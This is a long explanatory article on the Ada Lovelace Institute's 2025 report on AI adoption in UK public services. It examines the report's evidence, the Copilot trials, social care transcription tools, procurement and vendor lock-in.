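# "Learn fast and build things": the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 report on AI in the UK public sector

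## What the report is, how it was made and what it recommends

"Learn fast and build things" is a policy briefing on artificial intelligence in British public services, based on six years of research. Anna Studman, Imogen Parker and Elliot Jones wrote it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies how data and AI affect people, and the institute published it on 14 March 2025. "Public sector" here means central government, local councils, the NHS, schools, the police and the other bodies that provide public services. Studman, Parker and Jones reviewed more than 30 of the institute's publications to identify what tends to help or hinder these bodies when they adopt AI.

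The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. The foundation's project page, *Ada Lovelace Institute*, puts the founding commitment at £5 million. The founding partners included the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) gives its mission as ensuring that data and AI "work for people and society", and describes it as independent of government and the tech industry. The strategy also lists influencing policy as one of the institute's three kinds of work, alongside building evidence and bringing people together, so the report comes from an organisation that promotes policy positions as well as publishing research.

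The title plays on "move fast and break things", Facebook's early motto and now shorthand for releasing technology first and repairing the damage later. It changes both verbs but keeps "fast", which fits the report's stance. The report is friendlier to the government's plans than the title might suggest, and its disagreement is over what the state should do quickly. Parker (2025), in *'Radical reimagining'*, a column about the report, presents its lessons as a help to ministers who want "to accelerate the use of AI in policymaking and public services".

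### The week of publication

Ministers wanted the public sector to adopt AI quickly. In January 2025 the technology investor Matt Clifford, whom the technology secretary had commissioned, delivered the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which urged the public sector to "rapidly pilot and scale AI products and services". On 13 March, the day before the report came out, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, called AI "a golden opportunity" and promised to send teams into every department. He also attacked "a sort of cottage industry of checkers and blockers", by which he meant regulators and planning consultees (*PM remarks on the fundamental reform of the British state*, 2025).

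Commentators remember the line from that week that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI can do "better, quicker and to the same high quality and standard". The wording comes from a Downing Street press release of the day before the speech, the UK government's *Prime Minister* (2025). Parker attributes it to the speech, but the published transcript does not contain it. The same release gives a figure of £45 billion in savings and productivity gains. In his prepared remarks, Starmer attributes these to digitising government services, "before we even consider" AI, though people often attribute them to AI.

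To apply the rule, an official has to know whether the tool does the task better. That takes an evaluation, which is a structured test of how a tool affects outcomes, costs and people compared with doing the work another way. The press release gives one such result. Initial tests with the charity Citizens Advice showed that an AI helper for call centre workers could halve the time they take to answer complex questions. This is evidence on the "quicker" part of the rule, but it doesn't show whether callers got better advice. Studman, Parker and Jones want the government to fill roughly this gap.

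### A synthesis of the institute's own work

Parker lists the kinds of publication that went into the report: independent legal reviews, exercises in imagining possible futures, surveys, public deliberation, landscape reviews, technical analysis, ethnographic case studies and syntheses of expert views. They cover healthcare, education, local government and social care, along with topics that cut across services, such as transparency, accountability and biometric data. Five pieces of work from the institute's catalogue give an idea of the mix:

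- The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023) is an evidence review, written for policymakers, of general-purpose models such as GPT-4 that can produce text, images or audio.
- The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do public think about AI* (2023) is a review of existing research on public attitudes.
- The Citizens' Biometrics Council, which reported in 2021, was a public deliberation: members of the public heard from experts and argued the questions through before they gave their views on technologies such as facial recognition.
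- The Ryder Review of 2022 was an independent legal review, led by the barrister Matthew Ryder, of the rules on biometric data in England and Wales.
- For its research on procurement, the institute heard from people involved in buying AI. Global Government Forum's *What are we really talking about when we talk about AI?*, another column by Parker, relays their complaint that vague language leaves buyers without AI expertise to work out for themselves which technology suits their problem.

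These designs suit different questions. A legal review can identify a gap in a statute, and a deliberation can show what people think after several hours of discussion, which may differ from what they would tell a pollster. Neither can show whether a tool saves nurses time.

The institute says its lessons are not comprehensive but were chosen because they kept coming up in its case studies, according to Mark Say's *Ada Lovelace Institute highlights issues for AI in public services*. Neither Parker's account of the method nor the press coverage mentions a rule for including studies or for deciding between two that disagree. A systematic review has both rules, and it fixes in advance where to search and what will count, so that another team can repeat the exercise and challenge the result. Brunel University's *Report on Informed AI Adoption in Government* describes a systematic review on a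 related topic, in which the civil servant Akachukwu Okoli examined more than 40 empirical studies of how public bodies adopt AI.

A synthesis of one's own work is still useful. If researchers who sit in on council meetings, lawyers who read statutes and members of the public who deliberate about biometrics all run into the same obstacle, the finding is unlikely to be the result of any single method. The authors also know the research first-hand, including details left out of the abstracts.

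But "kept coming up" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 30-odd publications are not independent observations. The same organisation chose the topics, and its publications draw on one another. For example, the review of public attitudes cites two other Ada Lovelace Institute reports from the same year as having made the case for public participation. The review also summarises other people's studies, so a lesson based on it is two steps removed from the original survey responses. The method also can't show how common a problem is across thousands of councils, hospitals and schools, because nobody drew the cases as a sample.

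The report's claims that something is missing are the most open to challenge. "Learn fast and build things" states that evidence for the effectiveness of AI tools is lacking. A review of the institute's own work can establish that the institute has not found such evidence, but finding out whether it exists elsewhere would take a wider search.

Some of the evidence is also old. *Foundation models in the public sector* dates from October 2023 and uses GPT-3 and GPT-4 as its notable examples, and the biometrics work predates ChatGPT. The institute's findings about contracts, records and public trust will probably still apply as models change, but its findings about how well the tools perform will go out of date much sooner.

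The institute has since held others to a stricter standard. In May 2026 it criticised research on AI and productivity for, among other faults, using positive findings selectively, according to Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. The institute's own synthesis is open to the opposite complaint, because it states no rule for selecting evidence and a reader cannot tell whether it left out cases where adoption went smoothly. There is no sign that it did, but an explicit rule would have settled the question.

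Within two weeks of the institute's report, in late March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee published its own report on AI in government, which provides an outside check. This House of Commons committee examines whether public money is well spent. Sanchez-Graells's *New UK report on Use of AI in Government contains exportable lessons* lists the committee's conclusions, many of which resemble the institute's: poor data, slow progress on transparency, no system for learning from pilots, and weak procurement. The committee also stressed out-of-date computer systems and a shortage of digital skills, which accounts of the institute's report hardly mention. This difference would be expected if the institute, which studies law, ethics and public attitudes, mostly finds problems in those areas, but the evidence is too weak to support even a guess that this is the reason.

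### The four groups of lessons

The report sorts its lessons under four headings, addressed to governments and policymakers:

- Contextualise AI: agree on what the word covers, deal with weaknesses in the data, and treat each tool as part of the service around it.
- Learn what works: find out where public bodies are using AI, and test whether it improves on existing methods.
- Deliver on public expectations and public sector values: buy and govern AI in ways that earn public licence, meaning public acceptance that a use of AI by the state is legitimate.
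- Think beyond the technology: prepare for AI's effects on jobs, trust, inequality and the environment, and redesign services where the easy course would be to automate them as they stand.

The groups overlap. Parker brings up procurement under both the second and the third, which is reasonable because a contract determines both what a buyer can find out about a tool and how fair the tool has to be.

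The first group underlies the rest. Its simplest point is that a lack of clear terminology "is inhibiting learning and effective use", as *Learn fast and build things* says in a passage quoted in Government Transformation's *New report calls for strategic rethink in Government AI adoption*. If one council counts a chatbot as AI and another counts a spreadsheet formula, nobody can add up or compare their results. The report credits i.AI, the government's in-house AI team, with a taxonomy that makes a start on this, but says much remains to be done. The complaint from buyers supports the point about terminology, though it shows confusion and extra work rather than any measured loss.

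"Learn fast and build things" calls data "never neutral, often partial", because records under-represent some people, including those who are not online, and different offices record and understand the same thing in different ways. A tool trained on such records will have the least information about the people whom services already find hardest to reach. More computing power does not fix that. This lesson has better outside support than most of the others, since the Public Accounts Committee also found poor data quality and data-sharing.

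The Ada Lovelace Institute calls its whole approach "sociotechnical", by which it means that a technology changes the setting it enters and the setting changes how the technology works. It therefore considers AI tools together with the people, rules and institutions around them. For example, the report says that some frontline staff have held back from using AI tools that they do not regard as "defensible and legitimate". Even an accurate risk score has no effect if the social worker who receives it would not be willing to defend it to a family or a court.

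This approach is partly a choice of perspective, which no study could refute. But it also includes the empirical claim that the same tool will do well in one place and badly in another for reasons unrelated to its code. If so, a supplier's accuracy figures are not enough to decide whether a hospital should buy the tool, and a successful pilot in one hospital is limited evidence that it will work in the next. If outcomes closely followed technical accuracy wherever the tool was used, the approach would lose most of its practical value.

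### "Building blocks": the recommendations of May 2025

The lessons say what to attend to, and mostly stop short of naming who should do what. The institute did that two months later in a separate blog post, "Building blocks", which makes four recommendations. David Harrison, in *Strengthening AI Foundations in the Public Sector*, a commentary on the website of the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the four:

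1. Create a What Works Centre for AI in public services, a central body to collect and share evidence on which tools work in which settings.
2. Strengthen the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's standard form for publishing details of the algorithmic tools that public bodies use, and make it mandatory across government.
3. Set up a taskforce to help local authorities buy AI that fits public values and central government's standards.
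4. Fund research and dialogue on public attitudes, so that they can shape policy and design.

The post's four recommendations do not match its four groups of lessons one to one. The institute based them on the parts that a minister could delegate to an official. The first two recommendations both serve "learn what works", and the other two serve public expectations and values. Shared terminology and better data get no recommendation of their own. The redesign of services, which Parker calls "perhaps the most interesting yet hardest lesson", gets none either, unless public dialogue is the way to achieve it.

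### First reception

Trade press coverage emphasised different parts of the report. *Some frontline professionals reluctant to use AI tools, research finds* (Allott, 2025), published in Civil Service World on the same day as the report, led on distrust among staff and the missing evidence. Say gave more space to the four groups and to openness in procurement. Government Transformation presented the report as a call for a "strategic rethink", a rather more combative description than Parker's own. *Ada Lovelace Institute Calls for Smarter AI Adoption in Public Sector* (Werner, 2025) followed a week later from BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems and so has a commercial interest in more checks.

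All four pieces summarise the report without disputing its findings, and none quotes a supplier, a minister or an outside researcher. Parker's columns are not independent coverage either, since Global Government Forum's *Making AI work for people and society* introduces them as a regular series that the site invited Parker to write. Published criticism of the report is hard to find, but that is weak evidence that people agreed with it, because the journalists who covered it do not appear to have asked anyone who might disagree. Parker conceded that for "those deep in the field" much of the report "won't be novel".

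## Evidence on where AI is used and whether it works

"Learn fast and build things" argues that government can't tell which AI tools to spend money on expanding, because nobody has a full list of the tools in use and public bodies have properly evaluated few of them. Public bodies also mean different things by "AI", so nobody can compare their results. Incomplete or biased records limit what even a good tool can do.

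That conclusion rests mainly on the shortage of evaluations. A department can test a tool well without a national register or an agreed taxonomy, but it would struggle to find out whether councils had already tested the same tool, or whether their "AI assistant" was similar to its own.

### Definitions, data and the missing register

Loose definitions of AI can lead to bad spending. Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, told MPs at an October hearing that people often cite results from narrow or older kinds of AI to justify investment in generative AI, which produces text or images (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Software that spots tumours on scans may be excellent, but its success is no reason to expect a chatbot to handle benefit queries well. Marcus did not name a spending decision that went wrong in this way, so the size of the problem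 is unknown.

Outdated computer systems, which officials call "legacy" systems, add to the problem of poor data. The government had listed 72 of them as its highest risks, and 21 still lacked money for repairs, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025). Jason Liggins, who runs the data centre company Crown Hosting, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that government calls every system outside the public cloud "legacy", including new ones. If so, the official figures mix failing systems with working ones that are hosted outside the public cloud.

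The Ada Lovelace Institute had already complained in *AI in the public sector* (2024) that nobody had a duty to track where AI was in use. The paper cites a National Audit Office survey from the previous year, in which 37% of public bodies were using AI and another 37% were piloting or planning it. The institute thought this was probably an underestimate. Officials also can't use these percentages to find out which council already runs a particular tool.

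The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is meant to supply that kind of detail, and the government publishes the completed forms. The institute wanted teams to file a record as soon as a tool entered piloting and to update it when they changed or retired the tool. MPs counted only 33 records in the register in January 2025, two months before the report came out. By comparison, 85 local authorities used a single AI transcription product during 2025 (Parker, 2026, *Scribe and prejudice?*).

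Computer Weekly found that none of the recommendations in the government's January 2025 AI plan mentioned transparency requirements. This gap remained in July 2026, when the civic technology charity mySociety called for public bodies to report the AI systems they develop and use as structured data, which a computer can search and count (*What do we need to better understand government use of AI?*, 2026). Even a complete register would show only where the tools are, and finding out whether they work is a separate and more expensive job.

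### What a good evaluation would include

The report calls the shortage of evidence "surprising", as Allott notes, and says it extends even to technical performance. *Do we need a ‘What Works Centre’ for public sector AI?* (Parker, 2025) says evaluators should compare an AI tool with other ways of doing the job, work out whether it is worth the money, look at its effects on the service and the people in it, and repeat the evaluation as models change.

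If a council bought software to draft letters to tenants, a fair comparison would include the present method and a cheap alternative, such as better templates. The costs would include the hours staff spend checking drafts. Evaluators would check whether tenants understood the letters and whether some groups got worse ones. If the supplier replaced the underlying model, the evaluators would have to repeat at least some of these tests.

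That is a lot to ask of a small council, and not every tool needs it. The government has already provided guidance in an annex on AI to the Magenta Book, its manual for evaluators, but getting busy organisations to carry out evaluations is harder.

### Two evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot

The government's biggest published test of an AI assistant ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the state's shared digital services, gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. In a survey near the end, 7,115 users estimated how much time they saved on an average day, choosing from ranges that went from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The GDS report *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gives an average saving of 26 minutes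 a day, calculated from the midpoint of each range, with the top range counted as 60 minutes. Marcus gave MPs the figure as 20 minutes. About 82% of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

There was no comparison group, and nobody timed the work. None of the ranges covered people whom Copilot slowed down, which biases the average time saved upwards, but counting "more than an hour" as exactly an hour biases it downwards.

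Respondents were probably keener users than licence holders overall. Only 2% of respondents had not used Copilot at all, whereas the usage data showed around 20% of licence holders inactive in a given month. The two measures cover different periods, but the gap is wide. A written ministerial statement, published by UK Parliament (2025), nevertheless called the methodology "robust". GDS was more careful and advised readers to consider self-reported savings alongside other research on how far such figures can be trusted.

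The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, did its own evaluation. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences over the same three months. About 70% went to volunteers and 30% to staff the department picked at random. The department asked users to keep a diary for a week rather than give one overall estimate. For each task, they were to record how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. About a third of users returned a diary.

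Unlike GDS, the department also counted time as lost if a user threw away what Copilot produced or did a task only because Copilot was there. For example, twenty minutes spent making an image that nobody would otherwise have made counted as twenty minutes lost. This sensibly avoids counting busywork as a gain, but it is a little harsh, because some of the extra tasks may have been worth doing.

Most kinds of task still showed small time savings, with the largest in written work, but scheduling and image generation took longer. Those two results rest on 14 and 22 diary entries. 72% of users were satisfied or very satisfied, but the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement.

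To check the diaries, researchers watched six people do tasks with Copilot and five do them without. Copilot users wrote emails and report summaries faster and better than non-users, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, though they saved very little time on emails. Marcus told MPs that the tool made data analysis and work in Excel and PowerPoint worse. All of these comparisons are weak evidence because the researchers observed only eleven people.

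Press coverage went too far in treating the department's result as a sign that Copilot does not raise productivity. The department said its design lacked a counterfactual (a measure of what would have happened without the tool), and a focus group of six colleagues could easily miss a modest gain. The department could have learned much more than it did from either survey by comparing the output of staff who won one of the random licences with that of similar staff who did not.

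### From minutes to money

Productivity is the ratio of what an organisation produces to what it uses. Saved minutes raise it only if staff use them to produce more or better work, or if the organisation needs less of their time. The table converts the 26 minutes into money using an illustrative hourly employment cost of £25, which does not come from the trial.

| Step | Result | What has to be true |
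|---|---|---|
| Daily saving | 26 minutes | Staff can judge how much time they saved |
| Yearly saving per person | 97.5 hours, or 13 days | The autumn's savings last for 225 working days |
| Value per person | About £2,440 | An hour of staff time is worth its £25 cost |
| Value for 20,000 people | About £49 million | People who ignored the survey save as much as those who replied |
| Gain to the public | £49 million less costs | Staff put every freed minute to good use |

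The total falls to £39 million if only the 80% of licence holders who were active save 26 minutes, and to £17 million if only the survey's respondents do. But the tool doesn't need to save 26 minutes to be worth buying. If the licence and training cost £250 a year, ten hours of useful work, or less than three minutes a day, would cover that.

So Copilot could still be good value even if the self-reports are badly inflated. The last row of the table matters more, and the Department for Business and Trade looked for an effect there and did not find one. Even a real gain in output would not save the Treasury money unless departments employed fewer people or avoided hiring.

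### The £45 billion estimate

The government's estimate of up to £45 billion a year from digital technology has the same problem on a much larger scale. Up to £36 billion of that would come from "simplifying and automating delivery", according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) how it had reached the total. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the October hearing that the method assumed 100% of routine tasks could be automated.

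An estimate made that way is an upper limit, because every routine task that cannot be automated, or that still needs a person to check it, lowers the total. "Up to" is therefore accurate, but people can easily leave it out of a speech or a budget. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the committee that he did not know what a routine task was and doubted that the government did. He expected large benefits in the long run, but thought that for now working wi-fi and faster laptops would often help more.

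When asked whether the government's ambitions were achievable, Marcus replied that the evidence wasn't there "at the moment", which is defensible. Marcus also cited an MIT study suggesting that only 5% of companies that had integrated AI saw revenue accelerate. This is much weaker support, because a council can improve its services without earning revenue.

In May 2026 the institute developed these objections in a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies. It says that researchers rarely count the technology's lifetime cost, seldom follow up on pilots, and often rely on AI companies for funding or framing, as Parker (2026) explains in *Measuring up*. Some researchers ask an AI model which parts of a job AI could do, often without consulting anyone who does the job. The briefing's remedies include reporting ranges, checking people's estimates against observed work, and measuring errors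 and service quality as well as time.

The criticism of self-reported time closely applies to the GDS trial, although Parker says the briefing was not meant to single out particular studies. Civil Service World quotes the briefing's warning that one estimate can "contribute to decisions to spend billions". The briefing reviews methods and doesn't measure productivity itself, so it gives reasons to distrust the headline numbers but doesn't provide a better estimate.

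### Transcription in social work

Social workers spend much of their week writing records, and transcription tools can draft these from recorded conversations. Marcus told the October hearing that one such tool had falsely recorded an episode of suicidal intent for a client. The institute's February 2026 study appears to describe the same case. Its researchers worked across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to a commentary by the social enterprise CASCAIDr (2026).

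Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the study at a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. The team did 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools. One interviewee found that a draft record mentioned symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had discussed, and removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Others found wrong names, or drafts that focused on the weather and pets rather than a child's distress at home.

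Most of the same people liked the tools very much. Some halved the time they spent on documents, and some were working normal hours for the first time in years. They could look at a child instead of a laptop. But the time saved varied widely, partly because some people checked the drafts more carefully than others. One social worker might read a draft in two minutes, while another checked it line by line and saved no time. A quick check makes the tool look efficient but lets more errors through, so a study that measures only time will make careless users look better.

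No interviewee told Bruff's team that an error had got past their own checks, but several had seen likely errors in colleagues' records. The study's 39 interviews, mostly with people who already used the tools, can show that serious errors occur and that checking is inconsistent, but not how common either is. The researchers also had no count of errors in the notes that tired social workers type from memory, and Parker accepts that the AI records may turn out to be as good or better.

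Dumfries and Galloway Council planned a stronger test of Magic Notes, a transcription tool. Before adopting it, the council studied how its children's social workers spent their time and found that a third of it went on administration. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service, told the CELCIS webinar that a pilot in the adult protection team had saved up to nine hours a week on average. The council planned to repeat the time study after a year of full use, which would allow a before-and-after comparison, although other changes over the year could also affect the result.

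### Do results from 2024 still apply?

The Copilot trials tested models from autumn 2024, which were much weaker than those on sale in late 2026, so their findings about Excel, slides and invented facts are poor guides to what an assistant can do now. A department would be making a mistake if it turned down a tool today because of the 2024 diaries or bought one because of the 26 minutes.

Other findings depend less on the model. People are still bad at estimating their own time, and if a tool frees an hour, a manager can still fill it with more cases. One team leader told the institute that this might happen in social work. Better models may also make checking harder in one respect, because people pay less attention when mistakes are rare. Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries is harder to notice than a false statement.

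Much of the newer work concerns different tools. *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments* (Love, 2026) describes more than a dozen experiments at the Department for Business and Trade, including quick reviews of policy evidence and a tool that answers staff questions about HR rules. These experiments are useful for learning how to run a project, but they do not replace a repeat of the Copilot trial with a current model, randomly allocated licences and a measure of the work produced.

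### Pilots, and how government learns from them

The UK government reasonably replies that if models change every few months, a two-year evaluation will describe a product that no longer exists. It argues that it is better to run many small trials, drop the failures quickly and build on the rest, an approach it calls "test and learn". Its *Roadmap for modern digital government* names the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a set of projects in different departments, as the main way of doing this.

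The approach requires somebody to collect the lessons. Parker quotes the Public Accounts Committee's March 2025 finding that government had "no systematic mechanism" for this. The committee told DSIT to set one up.

In May 2025 the government's i.AI team launched an AI Knowledge Hub, where public servants can find examples, guidance and good practice. This meets part of the need that the committee identified. But users supply the hub's content, and people are more inclined to write up a success than a failure. Readers also have to judge for themselves how good the evidence is. In June i.AI explained how it evaluates its own products.

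By June 2026, after ten months of the Exemplars, government was moving to a smaller number of large projects delivered in close partnership with departments, according to the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026). GDS presents the change as a result of lessons from the programme. Having fewer projects makes serious evaluation more affordable, but larger projects make a wrong choice more expensive. The institute's objection would still hold if departments chose the projects based on enthusiasm and self-reported time savings.

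### A What Works Centre for AI

The institute's own solution is a What Works Centre for AI, which it recommended in May 2025. Britain already has several What Works centres, in areas such as education and crime prevention. The best known is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments. Parker wants the AI centre to start from problems in public services, such as slow benefits assessments or fraud, and compare AI with other ways of tackling them. It would also collect past cases and help frontline staff judge new tools.

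NICE can draw on hundreds of thousands of studies, as Parker says, but the institute's main complaint is that there are barely any studies of public sector AI. A centre that only reviewed evidence would soon have none left to review. To be useful, it would have to commission trials quickly enough to keep up with AI products. Parker's article gives no budget or timetable for this.

The new centre would also join several bodies doing related work. The Evaluation Task Force already advises departments on method, the Knowledge Hub collects cases, and i.AI tests the tools it builds. According to Parker, the government was also setting up an AI Economics Institute by May 2026. Parker thinks the centre would complement existing bodies and suggests it could coordinate reviews of tools that several services use.

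The case for that role is strongest for transcription tools. Many councils are buying similar products, and each has had to run its own pilot, sometimes with the supplier's help. Councils with small digital teams told Bruff that they could not afford the evaluations they wanted. One shared study could compare the products on accuracy, bias and the time needed to check their output, so that each council would not have to repeat the work. An existing body could do this if ministers funded it and made it responsible, so the case is stronger for a shared evaluator than for a new institution.

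Independence is the main reason to prefer a separate centre. Parker suggests that such a centre could reassure a public worried about the speed of adoption and the influence of private companies, depending on how independent it was. DSIT promotes AI across the public sector and includes i.AI, which builds some of the tools, so an evaluator inside DSIT would have to be willing to tell colleagues that a product had failed.

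## Buying and governing AI

A council has the best chance of finding out whether a transcription tool works before it signs the contract, when it can ask for test results, insist on a trial and add a right to end the contract. After signing, it depends on what the supplier agreed to. The report, as quoted by Allott, calls public sector procurement of AI "not fit for purpose". If that is right, it helps to explain why good evaluations are scarce. The Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025) reports that UK government contracts for AI projects reached £573 million by August 2025, more than in the whole of 2024.

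### How a public body buys a tool

*Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024) divides a purchase into five stages. A council defines its problem, picks a route to market, decides what kind of tool it wants, tests and contracts for one, and checks the results. The route to market may be an open tender or a framework, a list of suppliers that already meet certain terms.

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, sets the general rules for public purchases but does not mention AI. Buyers must also follow data protection law and the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires them to consider how a decision affects groups such as disabled people and ethnic minorities.

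A council can also get AI without a new purchase, when a supplier adds it to software the council already runs. Machirori and Studman leave out these upgrades and the tools that councils build themselves. Omitting the upgrades matters more now that ordinary office software often includes an AI assistant.

### The studies behind "not fit for purpose"

The claim draws on two papers about local government in England. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 pieces of legislation, guidance and policy, all from before the July 2024 election. It found more than 50 terms related to social benefit, including 14 for fairness and eight for transparency, and some were used interchangeably. The documents also gave buyers no standard way to weigh competing demands, such as a cheaper bid against a more transparent one. This shows that the guidance was untidy, but not that anyone bought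 a bad tool because of it.

*Spending wisely* bases that connection on testimony. Machirori and Studman, who call their work "a small piece of research", interviewed 29 experts from 19 organisations, including suppliers, regulators and academics, and held a workshop with 17 people. Of the 19 participants they thank by name, only four worked for a council, though others may have preferred to stay anonymous. The researchers did not examine a sample of contracts or count failed purchases, so their work is weak evidence of how often purchases go wrong, though it is good evidence of how they do.

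### One purchase, stage by stage

Problems can start before a council contacts an AI supplier. Interviewees told Machirori and Studman that some councils buy AI because they feel pressure to innovate, save money and keep up. Data specialists complained that colleagues consulted them too late or not at all. For example, a council that wants a tool to draft social workers' case notes might choose a product and only then ask where the supplier stores recordings of visits to children's homes.

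Clearer guidance would help. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI*, written partly in response to *Spending wisely*, now offers questions to ask suppliers and advice on contract clauses. But it does not replace the more specialised guidance, so buyers have another document to read.

Suppliers bidding for a council contract know much more about their products than the council does. One may advertise high accuracy but refuse to reveal how its model works, citing intellectual property. Machirori and Studman heard that buyers often don't know exactly what information to request, which makes suppliers more likely to refuse to share any. They also heard that some suppliers exaggerate how many councils use their product and how well it works, because councils rarely share their experiences with each other.

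The two researchers think an assessor needs full access to the supplier's data. That seems too strict for a transcription tool. A council could learn a great deal by running the tool on its own test recordings, with a range of accents and background noise, and counting the errors. Access to training data matters more for a tool that predicts which families are at risk, since a council can't check those predictions against a recording.

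Published records would make exaggeration harder. If earlier buyers had filed entries under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the council could find those buyers and ask how the tool had performed. The report also says, in a passage that Say quotes, that "there is more incentive to build in fairness" if buyers and companies know that others will scrutinise their decisions. This is plausible, but a register that lists tools without their results would put little pressure on suppliers.

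The council may also have few suppliers to choose from. Machirori and Studman's participants said that high minimum contract values on central government frameworks shut out small firms, and that some of the vendors listed there only resell technology developed by others. However, Nick Davies of the Institute for Government told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that small and medium-sized firms' share of local government procurement spending rose from 24% to 30% between 2018 and 2023. These figures cover everything councils buy, so AI could still be an exception. Even if several small firms sell transcription tools, the tools might all run on one large company's model, which would limit the council's choice of technology.

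### Vendor lock-in

Vendor lock-in means that a buyer depends on one supplier because leaving would cost too much or be technically hard. Suppose the council pays £100,000 a year for its tool and a rival offers an equally good one for £80,000. Switching would save £60,000 in fees over a three-year contract, but if retraining staff, moving records and reconnecting the case management system would cost £70,000, the council will keep its current supplier. That supplier could raise its price to about £103,000 a year without losing the council's business.

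A contract clause could require the supplier to hand over all records in a standard format and help with the move. If that cut the switching cost to £30,000, leaving would save the council money. The council has to get the clause before it signs, because afterwards the supplier has no reason to agree to it.

Data can also lock the council in to a supplier. Machirori and Studman report that councils have given suppliers data to develop a tool without knowing whether they would get the data back, or whether they would later have to pay for insights drawn from it. A contract can settle who owns the recordings, whether the supplier may train AI on them and what happens to them when the contract ends.

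*Measuring up*, the institute's May 2026 briefing on productivity claims, links weak evidence to lock-in. A single estimate can "lock in technology choices for years to come", according to a passage quoted by Civil Service World. If the council signs a long contract because of an inflated estimate of time saved, a better study two years later may come too late to help.

### A taskforce for councils

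Council staff told Machirori and Studman that they had no clear path to redress when a tool performed badly, even where the supplier had broken its contract. The most direct remedy is a model contract, which could state the results the council expects, who will measure them and what the supplier owes if it misses them. A small council may struggle to win such terms from a large company on its own, but if most councils used the same terms, a company that refused them would lose much of its market.

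Machirori and Studman propose giving this work to a National Taskforce for Procurement of AI in Local Government, which central and local government would own jointly for at least three years. It would write contract templates, find out what councils are buying, tidy up the guidance and design training. The researchers point to American public bodies that have already begun writing such templates. Marcus told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that proposing a taskforce was "quite unusual" for the institute, but justified it on the grounds that the problems were so closely connected.

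The researchers first drafted separate recommendations for particular government bodies, but proposed a jointly owned taskforce instead after speaking to groups already working on the problem. MPs can ask a named department why it missed a deadline, whereas it is harder to tell who is responsible for a taskforce with several owners.

### Do the findings apply beyond councils?

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that many of its findings apply across the public sector, because private companies supply technology to all of it. The evidence on knowledge and lock-in supports this for central government. Davies told MPs that government often does not fully understand what it is buying, or how one purchase will constrain later ones. Sanchez-Graells reports in *Learning digital procurement's hard lessons* that the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, has urged departments to become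 more capable customers.

Central government has already had to escape one kind of lock-in. Jason Liggins of Crown Hosting told the same committee that departments could not leave some IT contractors because the departments' equipment was in the contractors' buildings. The government helped set up Crown Hosting so that departments could change contractors without moving their equipment.

Small suppliers do worse in central government than in councils. Their share of central government procurement spending fell from 12% to 7% while their share of council spending rose, and Davies attributes much of the difference to larger contracts.

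The two studies offer little direct evidence about the NHS. Software that counts as a medical device must already meet device regulations, so the complaint about missing checks applies less to clinical tools than to council software. Hospitals also buy a lot of administrative software, and the findings may apply to that.

A UN working group found an imbalance between states and companies in knowledge of "what AI is, how it works and what outcomes it produces", as Sanchez-Graells reports in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*. The institute's *Spending wisely* has the same phrase, and the UN group's next sentence closely resembles one in it. The group probably borrowed the finding from the institute, so it adds little independent support.

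### Assurance and liability

Assurance means checks, such as audits and impact assessments, that give a buyer reason to rely on a tool. The report says more assurance would bring AI into line with "other regulated sectors such as pharmaceuticals". On this view, a council should not have to investigate a transcription model from scratch, just as a hospital does not run its own clinical trial before ordering an antibiotic.

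The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug stays the same after approval, while a software company may change its model every few months. If the setting matters as much as the institute argues, no central approval could show that a tool will work well in every council. Central approval could still cover security, data handling and a minimum level of accuracy. Machirori and Studman want roughly this division of labour, so that assurance saves councils time they can spend on local questions.

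Marcus told MPs that without overall regulation of AI, liability may fall on the organisations that deploy it. A council remains responsible for its social care records whatever software drafts them, so if a false statement in a record led to a bad decision about a child, the family would challenge the council. The council could try to recover its costs from the seller only if the contract allowed it, and it might have no contract with the developer of the underlying model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Governments must fix procurement* points out that contracts often give governments no power to investigate the algorithm, so they may take the blame without being able to find out what went wrong. Marcus was describing a risk and did not cite a public body that had paid for a developer's mistake.

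Sellers accept part of this diagnosis. The trade association techUK said after a workshop in March 2026 that questions about liability, transparency and data ownership were going unanswered in conversations with vendors.

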